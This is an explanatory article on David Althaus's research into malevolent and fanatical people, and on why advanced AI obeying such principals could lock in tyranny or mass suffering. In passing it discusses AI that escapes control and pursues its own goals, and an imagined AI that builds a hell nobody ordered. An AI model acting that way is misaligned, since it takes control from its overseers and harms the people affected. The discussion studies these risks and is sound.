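# David Althaus on malevolent people, advanced AI and concentrated power

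## What does David Althaus mean by malevolence, and how did he come to connect it with AI?

David Althaus is a researcher who studies how the character and values of powerful people could shape humanity's long-term future. His main subject is malevolence, his shorthand for strongly elevated traits such as sadism and psychopathy. He thinks advanced artificial intelligence would greatly increase the damage a malevolent person could do. He writes mainly for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them are longtermists, who give great moral weight to people and other beings who may live in the far future.

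Althaus began his work on malevolence with *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), an essay he wrote with the researcher Tobias Baumann. Althaus and Baumann argued that dictators with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that similar people with better technology could do permanent harm. In 2024 Althaus and co-authors examined how to measure malevolence and how common it is. They concluded that people with worrying levels of it are numerous enough, and likely enough to gain and keep power, to affect the long-term future. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a much longer essay with Clare Harris as a co-author, appeared between late October 2025 and February 2026 and added fanaticism as a second human danger.

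Althaus has other interests, including psychotherapy methods and the use of social media to encourage forecasting. He says he once went too far towards the fringe, and he regrets the time he spent on topics such as "lab universes". He also says that he took a voluntary pay cut for several years and lived partly off savings. He has a role in grantmaking, so his views on priorities may influence where money goes as well as what people think. In an answer on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he wrote on a funder's behalf that it had planned to give about $30 million that year, might end up closer to $40 million, and could later give more than $100 million a year.

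### The Dark Tetrad and its common core

Althaus and Baumann look for an established psychological concept that covers what Hitler, Mao and Stalin had in common. They settle on the Dark Tetrad, four overlapping personality traits that psychologists have studied at length. The Dark Tetrad adds sadism to the older and better-known Dark Triad.

| Trait | What it involves | A mild, everyday form | An extreme form |
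|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends; indifference to morality; obsession with power or wealth | Flattering a boss | Killing former friends to secure one's rule |
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's importance; a need for admiration; little empathy; obsession with fame or power | Steering every conversation back to one's own successes | Building a nationwide cult around oneself |
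| Psychopathy | Boldness, callousness and impulsiveness; little empathy or guilt; antisocial behaviour | Letting a friend down badly and feeling no guilt | Murdering strangers without remorse |
| Sadism | Taking pleasure in the pain of others | Enjoying a political opponent's minor mishap | Enjoying the sight of torture |

The historical cases are at the far right of the table. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, one of his ministers, recalled that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann admit that judging the personality of the dead is uncertain. They also point out that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good, which would make their own case look stronger than it is.

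People who score high on one of the four traits are more likely than average to score high on the others, and to score low on altruism, humility and honesty. Psychologists found a similar pattern long ago in tests of mental ability, where people who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on puzzles and arithmetic. They summarised it as a general factor of intelligence, *g*. In 2018 the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed an equivalent for unpleasant traits, the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. It includes egoism, spitefulness, a lack of empathy and guilt, and moral disengagement (talking oneself out of feeling that one is doing wrong).

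The model splits a person's score on each trait into two parts, one that reflects D and one specific to that trait. Hilbig et al., writing as proponents of D, describe it as the underlying disposition from which every such trait arises as a "flavored" variant. On this view, narcissism and sadism are different expressions of the same readiness to put oneself first even when that harms others, together with beliefs that make doing so feel justified. The correlations alone cannot establish this causal theory, because some of the overlap comes from the definitions: a lack of empathy appears under both narcissism and psychopathy, and an obsession with power under both narcissism and Machiavellianism. Questionnaires for these traits will therefore agree to some extent whether or not the traits share a cause. Althaus's argument requires only that the traits cluster, so that a leader who shows one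 of them is more likely to have the others.

Althaus and Baumann don't think malevolence can be equated with a lack of empathy, although the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen has proposed this for human evil. Some psychopaths read other people extremely well, and autistic people tend to have less of certain kinds of empathy but are no more malevolent than anyone else.

They also treat dark traits as varying by degree, like extraversion and intelligence, rather than dividing people into the malevolent and the rest. Slight Machiavellian or sadistic tendencies, they say, are common. They keep the word "malevolent" for people who show clear signs of at least some highly elevated Dark Tetrad traits. Any estimate of how many malevolent people there are depends on where one chooses to set the threshold for "highly elevated". The term is also not a medical diagnosis. Psychiatrists mostly diagnose people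 whose traits have got them into trouble, and Althaus worries more about those with enough self-control to avoid it.

### Malevolent people and fanatics

Ideological fanaticism, the subject of the later essay, is a way of holding beliefs that combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. The most dangerous form needs all three. A Nazi who thought his racial theories were only probable could still change his mind, and a hateful person who rejected violence would do far less harm. Strong conviction alone is not fanaticism, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

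Fanatics differ from malevolent people mainly in what they want. Malevolent people are mostly self-centred, whereas fanatics will often sacrifice themselves, and many commit atrocities out of sincere moral conviction, without unusual dark traits. The serial killer Ted Bundy was malevolent but served no ideology, while a suicide bomber may be a fanatic and otherwise an ordinary person looking for meaning and belonging. Someone who wants wealth and status may accept a bargain, because other people can offer more of both, but a fanatic may see any bargain as betrayal and may want to apply the creed to the whole world. Many people with dark traits would also rather not have them, whereas fanatics are more likely to stand by what they want on reflection.

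Malevolence and ideological fanaticism often occur in the same person, especially in leaders of movements. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot as leaders with highly elevated dark traits. Narcissism may drive such people to invent a doctrine or remake an old one, while psychopathy and Machiavellianism help them handle the violence involved in leading a movement. The movement gives them millions of devoted followers who do not see what their leader is like, an advantage that a lone malevolent person lacks. Dark traits also make people more receptive to extremist ideas, since an ideology of hatred justifies cruelty they already find attractive.

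This overlap makes it hard to learn from history whether malevolence or fanaticism matters more. The essay counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest intentional mass killings since 1800. But Hitler, Stalin and Mao presided over several of the eight, and according to a note in the essay, the line between a leader's personality and ideology is blurry. The tally is therefore much stronger evidence for worrying about fanatical regimes with malevolent leaders than for worrying about fanaticism or malevolence alone.

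### The argument about AI

Althaus's central claim about AI begins with a point about power. In the past, a single person or small group could do enormous harm only by controlling a state. Whoever controls transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might be able to do such harm without controlling a state.

Researchers call the person or group whose wishes an AI system serves its principal. An intent-aligned AI reliably tries to do what its principal wants, good or bad. Much work in AI safety aims to make AI intent-aligned, because a powerful system that pursued its own goals could be disastrous. But if Stalin were its principal, an intent-aligned AI would try to do what he wanted.

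The last step in the argument is that some people want terrible things. Most selfish people are indifferent to strangers, but some malevolent people and some fanatics value the suffering of others for its own sake. The malevolent people enjoy it, while the fanatics believe their enemies deserve it. Althaus has sometimes called this problem "human misalignment". If such a person became the principal of a sufficiently powerful AI, successful intent alignment would help them get what they want.

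The results could last through value lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes permanent, for instance because AI suppresses all opposition. An existential risk is a risk of either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. It could also cause suffering on an astronomical scale, a danger researchers call an s-risk. Althaus reserves that term for risks of vastly more suffering than Earth now contains.

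Althaus focuses on people who want harm, although disease, hunger and carelessness have killed far more, because he thinks technology gradually removes the harms nobody wants. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, and he expects an advanced civilisation to eliminate most of what remains. The future would then depend increasingly on what powerful people want for its own sake. He made the same point to a reader who raised the immense suffering of wild animals. He replied that people who love wild nature do not love the pain in it, and that many would accept a way of removing the pain that left the landscape intact. Someone who wants the pain itself would not accept that solution.

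The argument is much more about how bad an outcome could be than how likely it is. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the very worst futures may come from AI that faithfully obeys the wrong people rather than from AI that escapes control. Someone could accept this and still think escape more likely. The argument's strength also depends on whether AI will obey anyone at all and whether malevolent people or fanatics are at all likely to end up in control, which the three steps leave open. If AI obeys no one, the principal's wishes matter less, though the principal's recklessness may have helped cause the failure.

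### From screening people to governing AI

AI was part of Althaus's argument from the start. In 2020, he and Baumann asked readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI and the means to live forever. The main change since then has been to the list of remedies.

The 2020 list followed from what psychologists believed about dark traits, which was that they are fairly stable over a lifetime, are influenced by genes and have no established treatment. Without a treatment, one can try to keep malevolent people out of powerful positions or to have fewer malevolent people, and the essay pursued both. It called for manipulation-proof measures of malevolence, meaning tests that a clever person could not easily game, for use on candidates for posts such as head of government or chief executive. It also suggested that if people ever use genetic technology to produce highly intelligent children,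 selecting against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies might be particularly important, though it urged extreme caution about unintended effects.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* does not include genetic selection among its proposed interventions. It proposes political measures, such as protecting liberal democracy and reducing polarisation, and measures aimed directly at AI, which it describes as more neglected and probably more effective. The AI measures include compute governance (control over who can obtain the advanced chips that AI requires), better protection against the theft of AI systems, and preventing AI-enabled coups, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. The essay also says that transformative AI might arrive by 2030. In that case genetic selection could hardly help, since a child whose parents had used it in 2020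 would be about ten.

Some of the change reflects the new topic, because a personality test for chief executives does little about a mass movement of sincere believers. The later essay still favours testing character, but now applies this to AI as well. It proposes benchmarks that check AI models for fanatical traits, and suggests screening the people whose ratings help to train them. It cites an episode from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic and racist text and called itself "MechaHitler". On this view, a model's character could matter even if humans lost control, since AIs with a compassionate disposition would create far less suffering than AIs with Stalin's. Althaus and his co-authors expected most of their future work to be on the AI side of the list.

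## How could a malevolent person with advanced AI do lasting harm?

Althaus and Baumann described four ways a malevolent person with advanced AI could ruin the long-term future. They might build AI recklessly and lose control of it, turn disputes into catastrophic conflicts, use new technology to torture on a vast scale, or rule forever. The person could lose control of the AI or end up at war without wanting to, but mass torture and permanent rule would happen because the AI obeyed.

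### Four routes to catastrophe

A careful developer of transformative AI watches for signs that the system is not doing what people intended, and delays or redesigns it if there are any. These precautions take time, and a rival may get ahead. Psychologists have linked dark traits, especially psychopathy, with extreme risk-taking, so Althaus and Baumann expect a malevolent project leader to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. The AI could then pursue goals of its own, and its maker would lose power along with everyone else. Plenty of people without dark traits also skip precautions under pressure, so malevolence increases this danger but is not its only source.

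Conflict is one route to lasting harm. Two sides in a dispute can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, but Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to make threats more readily and to care less about a peaceful bargain. They cite a study of criminal offenders, 45% of whom had been convicted of robbery or extortion. Antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among these offenders as in a comparison group. Another study found that people with dark traits make more use of "hard tactics" at work, such as threatening punishment. Neither study looked at heads of state, and office bullying is very different from nuclear brinkmanship. AI systems might also inherit a malevolent person's readiness to carry out threats and reluctance to compromise.

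*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that people tend to believe the threats of fanatics and malevolent people but doubt their promises. This makes the problem worse because the other side has little reason to accept a deal. In 1939, for example, Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war.

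The 2020 essay discusses sadism backed by technology in only one sentence. Past torturers needed guards and prisons, and their victims eventually died. Advanced AI might make it easy to inflict extreme suffering on enormous numbers of victims, potentially without end. The victims might include digital minds (minds that run on computers), if such minds can suffer.

To rule permanently, a tyrant would have to avoid the usual ways in which tyrannies end. Stephen Clare examines these in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. Totalitarian regimes, which demand that the population submit completely to the state, have fallen to foreign enemies, as the Nazis did after 12 years, or to internal resistance, or have changed after a leader died. A state with much better AI than its rivals might defeat or intimidate them,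 and AI surveillance might expose a resistance movement before it could organise.

The remaining obstacle is the ruler's death. Althaus and Baumann imagined a dictator who avoids it through mind uploading, which would copy his mind into a computer. Clare points out that the ruler need not survive, because he could order an AI to keep pursuing his goals after his death, make many copies of it and use error-correcting software to stop those goals from drifting. If the ruler were also sadistic, nobody would be left to restrain him. Althaus and Baumann call all such specific scenarios necessarily speculative.

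### What would have to happen first

Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, works backwards from the catastrophe to the conditions it requires. Humanity must develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks, and some AGI must end up valuing punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. He excludes AI that would destroy people only as a side effect of some other goal.

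Buhler imagines two developers. AliceLab has no bad intentions and is about to release Alice, which may be the first AGI. RedQueenLab is malevolent and may be just one person working in a bedroom. In one scenario, RedQueenLab releases its own AGI, the Red Queen, and no other AGI immediately overpowers it. The lab might manage this by stealing AliceLab's secrets, buying them from a criminal who stole them, or being a serious competitor all along without breaking any law.

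Alternatively, a malevolent person could take control of Alice. An important employee could do this through authorised access, as could someone in a political institution with enough coercive power over the company. An outsider could do it by hacking the system irreversibly. Better security would help against thieves and hackers, but much less against someone the company or government had put in charge.

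People with milder harmful values could also cause the catastrophe if the AI reasoned from those values to worse ones, or if a mistake in alignment distorted them. An attacker might also reverse Alice's goals. If she had wanted as much wellbeing as possible for as many beings as possible, the system would then pursue the opposite. The AI could do terrible things that nobody had asked for, so everyone else would not necessarily be safe if a malevolent person failed to align AI.

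Buhler applies much the same breakdown to AI that seeks conflict, but gives no probabilities for the steps. His list is most useful for showing how many separate ways such AI could arise.

### Three things an AI could be aligned with

Calling an AI "aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes or which values it follows. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six possible targets, which *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* groups into three: what the user wants now, what the user would want after idealisation, and a fixed set of principles.

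An AI that follows its user's current wishes offers no protection if the user is a sadist. Preference idealisation looks more promising. The AI would work out what its user would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the person they wished to be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version called coherent extrapolated volition. The idea is attractive because much cruelty rests on mistaken beliefs. For example, someone who wants to burn a witch would presumably no longer want to if they learned that witches don't exist.

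Althaus thinks some fanatics would keep their false beliefs even after a superintelligent AI had shown them the truth, because they would regard giving up those beliefs as the greatest possible evil. He expects them to use AI to make reality fit the beliefs instead. Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently acted partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

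*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and his co-authors, uses an imaginary case to argue that superintelligent AI might not correct a fanatic's beliefs. In 2040 the leader of a theocratic state obtains such an AI. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands, sponsored terrorism abroad and allowed the rape of female prisoners before their execution to ensure their damnation. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had been largely right. Even people with no fanatical beliefs resist admitting much smaller mistakes. Nothing in his life suggests that he would want to hear the truth, so an AI that cared about his interests might spare him that misery and reshape the world to match his faith. It might even build the hell he believes in without being told to.

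The example confuses the leader's wellbeing, which an AI would serve by sparing him misery, with his idealised preferences, which are what he would want if he knew more. A better-informed version of him might not want a hell at all, even if the real man would hate to become that person. But if the leader controls the AI, he can choose a method of idealisation that treats his scripture as beyond doubt. He may also wish to be more devout and unwavering than he is, and then making him "more like the person he wished to be" would make him worse.

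Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists smart enough to align a superintelligence might also be humble enough to see that they should not simply give it their own commandments. Althaus and his co-authors reply that a fanatical group could steal the technology, and that the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming more open-minded. But they accept that someone might design a form of idealisation that forces neutral learning, and that some fanatics might agree to it if told that more knowledge could only prove them right.

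Better information would do less to change a sadist than a theocrat, because the theocrat's wish for a hell depends on beliefs that could be false, while a person can enjoy watching pain without being mistaken about anything. Idealisation would help if the sadist wished to be different, as many people with dark traits do. But Althaus thinks others endorse their malevolent urges and see empathy as weakness.

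The remaining option is to align AI with principles that do not depend on any user. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a written constitution. Such principles could stop a malevolent customer from misusing an AI, but they protect much less against a malevolent person who controls the company and can rewrite them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the same point about fanatics, who might choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf* as the text to align AI with. The approach works if reasonable people choose the principles, so it still depends on who holds power.

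### Would a long reflection weed out bad values?

Some longtermists hope that humanity will hold a long reflection, a period of careful moral deliberation before it does anything irreversible. Giving every living person an equal say would seem fair, and a wide range of views might help people find better answers. People who still disagreed at the end could make moral trades, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it. For example, people who value only happiness and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to build a society that is both very happy and very wise.

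*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics would be poorly suited to such a process. Their certainty would keep them from looking for better answers, and their distrust of compromise would make moral trade difficult. Some of their goals would make such trade impossible, since no arrangement could satisfy both Jews and Nazis who want every Jew dead. Malevolent people who endorse their own sadism would present a similar problem, because further thought gives them no reason to change.

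Dividing up the universe would not solve the problem either. In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill raised the idea of giving each of ten billion people an equal share, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. A sadist could then do as he liked within his share. Althaus and his co-authors would therefore want any such settlement to ban the deliberate infliction of extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They admit that excluding fanatics from the deliberation raises the hard question of who decides which views are intolerable.

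It is unclear how often people would resist reflection. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that about 19% of their participants leaned against the idea that beliefs should change with the evidence. In the World Values Survey, more than half of respondents in Iran and more than 90% in Pakistan agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. These people gave their current views, without centuries to think or a superintelligent adviser, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that most people might put truth first after idealisation. Althaus's argument requires only that a minority would still resist and that some of them have power.

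### Who would want an eternal hell?

Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to look for people who say they want extreme suffering to last for ever. They analysed 1,084 of the responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks, did not report answering honestly, gave no valid age or gave badly inconsistent percentages.

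Participants rated three statements about eternal punishment on a seven-point scale. Many people agree with a dramatic statement without thinking it through, so the researchers also used a stricter measure. It counted only those who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and answered that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves unbearable pain forever.

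| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people for ever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion alone cannot explain the pattern, because most people in China are atheist or agnostic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also notes that Christianity and Islam reserve judgement for God, and that most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous.

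Support for creating hell correlated with sadism at 0.25 and with several questions about fanaticism at 0.26 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are in the direction Althaus would expect, but they are modest, and a person's sadism score would be a poor predictor of their answer.

The percentages are uncertain. Paid participants in online surveys often rush, and Althaus and his co-authors suspect that some read the question as little more than "Evil people: Yay or boo?" Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent. The samples did not represent national populations, and translation may have changed what the questions meant. Pakistan had the worst data, with only 13% of respondents passing the checks. Of those who passed, 51% agreed with creating hell, 25% agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5% met the full strict measure. Stricter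 exclusions, which left 748 people across the six countries, gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

Saying yes to a hypothetical question is also very different from building a torture system. Althaus and his co-authors reply that powerful AI could reduce this difference, since a ruler might only have to state a wish for the AI to carry it out. The survey gives some reason to think that more than a handful of people have such a wish. But it cannot show whether they would still have it after reflection, or how common it is among people likely to control AI.

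### Would powerful people just enjoy themselves?

Althaus does not expect suffering on the scale he fears most if the people who control AI mostly want comfort, status and long lives. He expects better technology to make unwanted harm easier to avoid, including the pain of wild animals and the harm done in producing meat. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, has argued that people will use future technology mainly for economic consumption, and Althaus finds this plausible.

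A commenter pointed out to Althaus that technology can make cruelty more profitable, as it did with factory farming, and that the best way to align AI might involve treating it terribly. Althaus agreed that technology does not reliably make people more moral. But he thought a selfish person would often accept resources from altruists in return for using a slightly less efficient method that caused much less suffering, while someone who wanted the suffering would refuse.

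Althaus gave a similar answer about conquerors such as Genghis Khan, who wanted an empire and did not need an ideology. He saw no reason why a pure conqueror would want to inflict extreme suffering forever, and thought such a person would be more open to reflection and compromise. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also suggests that most egoists would be content with a galaxy or two, while a fanatic's ambitions may have no limit.

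Althaus expects abundance to end most practical disputes, such as how to create jobs. If it does, a few sadists and fanatics could cause most of the suffering, even with selfishness by far the most common motive among the powerful.

### Two estimates of two different events

Clare introduced his work on stable totalitarianism in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). The term means a totalitarian regime that lasts for many thousands of years or forever. He originally put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. To get this figure, he multiplied a 10% chance that someone invents AI that gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3% chance that the first state to have it is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state makes its rule permanent.

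80,000 Hours has since revised the article, and its EA Forum notice, *Stable totalitarianism*, mentions changes made in response to feedback. The calculation now covers roughly the next century and uses a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone attempts it and a 5% chance that they succeed. The result is about 1 in 330, roughly a hundred times the original figure. Clare says he is very uncertain about all the inputs. The economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

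Althaus considered Clare's estimate of 1 in 30,000 much too low for the outcome that worried him, a totalitarian or fanatical regime that controls a non-trivial fraction of the universe and causes astronomical suffering indefinitely. He put the chance of that at "perhaps even more than 1%", though he admitted that he had not thought much about the number. He agreed with Clare that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. Both estimates could be right, because they are for different events. Althaus's regime needs much less territory than Clare's, but it must cause far more suffering than permanent oppression alone would require.

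Holding part of the future is easier than conquering all of it. Autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's economic output, and Althaus said they might keep a similar share of the future, though he called this extrapolation naive. Clare expects other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower because it would threaten them all. Althaus is less sure, since autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s.

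*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives further reasons why such a regime might survive. Internal protest did not bring down the most extreme regimes of the past. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI could make revolt even harder. Outsiders may not intervene if defence is much easier than attack. North Korea, for example, has used nuclear weapons to deter countries with far larger economies. Outsiders may also care more about non-interference than about suffering in distant places, especially if they doubt that digital minds can suffer.

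In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that several powers would share transformative AI. The forecast makes a divided future more plausible, but it doesn't cover whether a cruel regime would hold part of that future. Althaus thought that autocracies might cause fairly little suffering, and said that most people in China, apart from political prisoners and the Uyghurs, are probably doing fairly well. His estimate therefore depends less on how much of the future autocrats keep than on whether any of them want others to suffer and whether their neighbours would make the sacrifices needed to stop them.

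## How likely are malevolent people to lead AI companies or governments, and could they be screened out?

Some leaders would be malevolent even if leaders were no worse than anyone else. *What is malevolence?* (2024), by Althaus and his co-authors, discusses a survey of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, in which almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. It also reports that about 3% of visitors to a public website on the Dark Factor score at least as high as someone who agrees with every malevolent statement in its questionnaire. The site's visitors may not be typical of the public, and agreeing with a nasty statement has no consequences, so neither figure shows how many people are dangerous.

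Even a small percentage of malevolent people matters if enough people have a chance at power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of people are highly malevolent and that ten people will control the most important AI systems. If those ten were drawn at random from the population, the chance that at least one was highly malevolent would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If each were three times as likely to be malevolent, the chance would be about 46%. Althaus's argument is therefore much stronger if dark traits help people reach the top, but it does not depend entirely on this.

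### Are dark traits more common among leaders?

Companies rarely let psychologists assess their managers, but *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) studied 203 professionals whom seven companies had picked for management development programmes. Babiak interviewed them, read their personnel files, watched them at work and spoke to their colleagues, so the results did not depend on managers describing themselves honestly. He then rated each one on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a 20-item scale that Hare had developed.

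Nearly 4% of 203 corporate managers reached the threshold for psychopathy, compared with 0.2% of the general population, according to Green Left's *Corporate managers have more psychopathic traits, says study* (2011). That is only about eight managers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between roughly 2% and 8%. The managers' average score was lower than the general public's, so the finding is about a few extreme scorers and gives no reason to think that managers in general are callous.

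The size of the difference also depends on the comparison group. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Sanz-García and colleagues pooled results from 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults. *What is malevolence?* reports their estimate that psychopathy affects 1.2% of the general population, based on the checklist Babiak used. By that standard, it was about three times as common among his managers, not twenty times. Using all the available tests, Sanz-García and colleagues estimated 4.5% for adults in general and 12.9% for some professional groups, including managers and executives. The ratio is again about three, but the figure for adults in general could plausibly be as low as 1.6% or as high as 7.9%, and many of the tests relied on self-reports.

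A writer in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, described the evidence that psychopathy is more common in business as tentative, and considered Babiak's study perhaps the strongest. In that study, people who scored high on psychopathy tended to hold more senior positions. They got poor reviews for managing people and working in teams, but good ones for communication and strategic thinking. This may explain how such people get promoted, since the subordinates who see their worst behavior rarely decide promotions.

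The evidence on politicians is just as mixed. Maier and colleagues gave a six-question test of the Dark Factor to candidates for German state parliaments in 2022. On a five-point scale, the candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students had. That is a large gap, even though candidates have a strong incentive to make themselves look good. But students differ from politicians in age and many other ways, and most candidates never lead a government.

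Experts tend to rate US presidents as more narcissistic than the general population. In a 2012 study that Althaus and Baumann cite, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues used experts' ratings of presidents' personalities to measure psychopathic traits. They linked fearless dominance, the bold and socially confident side of psychopathy, to better-rated performance in office, and the impulsive and antisocial side to worse conduct. A president can therefore score high on part of a psychopathy scale without being cruel. Studies of executives and presidents mainly cover psychopathy and narcissism. Psychologists know much less about how common sadism is among leaders, although it is central to Althaus's worst scenarios.

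Some dark traits are more likely than not to be modestly over-represented among leaders, at least in Western democracies, where researchers collected most of the evidence. People with dark traits report a stronger wish for power, narcissists often make an excellent first impression, and Machiavellian people plan ahead and are willing to manipulate others. On the other hand, narcissists can lose support once people get to know them, and the impulsive side of psychopathy is associated with prison and homelessness. A study of 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work. A dictatorship, however, might select so strongly for ruthlessness that it hardly matters how common these traits are in the population.

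### Personality, ideology and circumstance

A malevolent leader is a special danger only if leaders affect what their countries do. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this by comparing economic growth before and after national leaders died in office. Such deaths are usually unrelated to the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Jones and Olken found that leaders affect growth, most strongly in autocracies, where fewer institutions can restrain them. This supports one of Althaus's premises, but it doesn't show which traits make the difference, and growth is a very different outcome from mass murder.

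Althaus and Baumann compare Stalin with Khrushchev and Gorbachev, who inherited his ideology and much of his political system but did far less harm. They also cite other powerful rulers, such as Juan Carlos I of Spain and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, who used their positions for relatively beneficial policies. These examples suggest that personality matters even when institutions are similar. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev also ruled in different times from Stalin, and a handful of chosen cases cannot separate the effects of a ruler's personality from those of the period.

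At least three other explanations could account for the apparent link between malevolent leaders and atrocities. People may see more cruelty in a leader in hindsight, once they know what he did. Another explanation is that political chaos both causes atrocities and favours people who are willing to betray and kill. Power may also corrupt people who were fairly ordinary before they had it. Althaus and Baumann accept that all of these are plausible. They call the evidence that malevolent rulers worsen broad dangers such as war and corruption "fairly weak" and say they are only somewhat confident in it.

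How well screening works depends partly on whether malevolent people seek power or power makes people malevolent. A test could stop some people who are already malevolent, but someone corrupted by power could pass it honestly and become dangerous ten years later.

Ideology is the strongest rival to malevolence as an explanation for mass atrocities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists the ten worst atrocities since 1800 and treats fanaticism as a major driver of all but the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. The essay identifies 116 episodes of intentional mass killing with more than 100,000 deaths each, and the ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths. In a separate breakdown of the larger episodes, it attributes 174 million deaths, or 69%, to fanatical actors and 40 million to actors without a fanatical ideology.

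The count depends on several choices. The authors split the Second World War into three entries. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they believe Stalin deliberately made it worse. They left out the famine during Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, because they think he did not intend it. For some nineteenth-century wars, they had to include deaths from hunger and disease. If they had adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the list and reduced the number of fanatical cases from eight to seven.

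Althaus and his co-authors are not historians, and they remain unsure about many of their classifications. But the general result does not depend on the doubtful cases. The Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion in China and the regimes of Stalin and Mao together almost certainly killed more than 100 million people, and fanaticism clearly played a part in all four.

In 2020, Althaus and Baumann already thought that ideologies had plausibly shaped history more than leaders' personalities had. They chose to work on personality partly because tens of millions of people were already opposing dangerous ideologies and very few were working on malevolence. Extra effort might therefore achieve more on malevolence, even if personality isn't the bigger cause. The worst leaders in history were often both malevolent and fanatical, which fits the view that personality made some fanatical regimes much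 worse. It gives less support to the idea that keeping malevolent people out of power would have prevented most of the killing.

### Why the most dangerous people escape diagnosis

A malevolent person with self-control, a successful career and no wish to change has no reason to visit a psychiatrist. Much of what psychologists know about psychopathy comes from studying people who were caught and imprisoned.

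The standard tests reflect this history. One group of items on Hare's checklist covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because patience helps in gaining power. But the more patient person gets a lower total score. *Reimagining Malevolence*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly argues that current tests pick out the people who do the most visible harm, who may not do the most harm overall.

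Ordinary judgement is not much better. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. Winston Churchill saw that mistake but thought he was right to trust Stalin, and Harry Truman also believed Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that these leaders may have expressed some of this trust out of diplomacy. Many other people suspected the dictators early on, but without agreed evidence their warnings looked like slander, and repeating them under Hitler or Stalin was dangerous.

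Sincere belief in a cause doesn't rule out malevolence either. Stalin repeatedly risked his life and went to prison for communism, and Althaus and his co-authors think he sincerely believed in it. A narcissist may sincerely believe that only he can save the world and that anyone who gets in his way deserves to be crushed. Althaus and his co-authors add that some of their own interest in malevolence came from dealing with highly narcissistic and Machiavellian people within effective altruism. If they are right, a company founder's sincere concern about the dangers of AI is weak evidence about whether the founder has dark traits.

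### What could a test measure?

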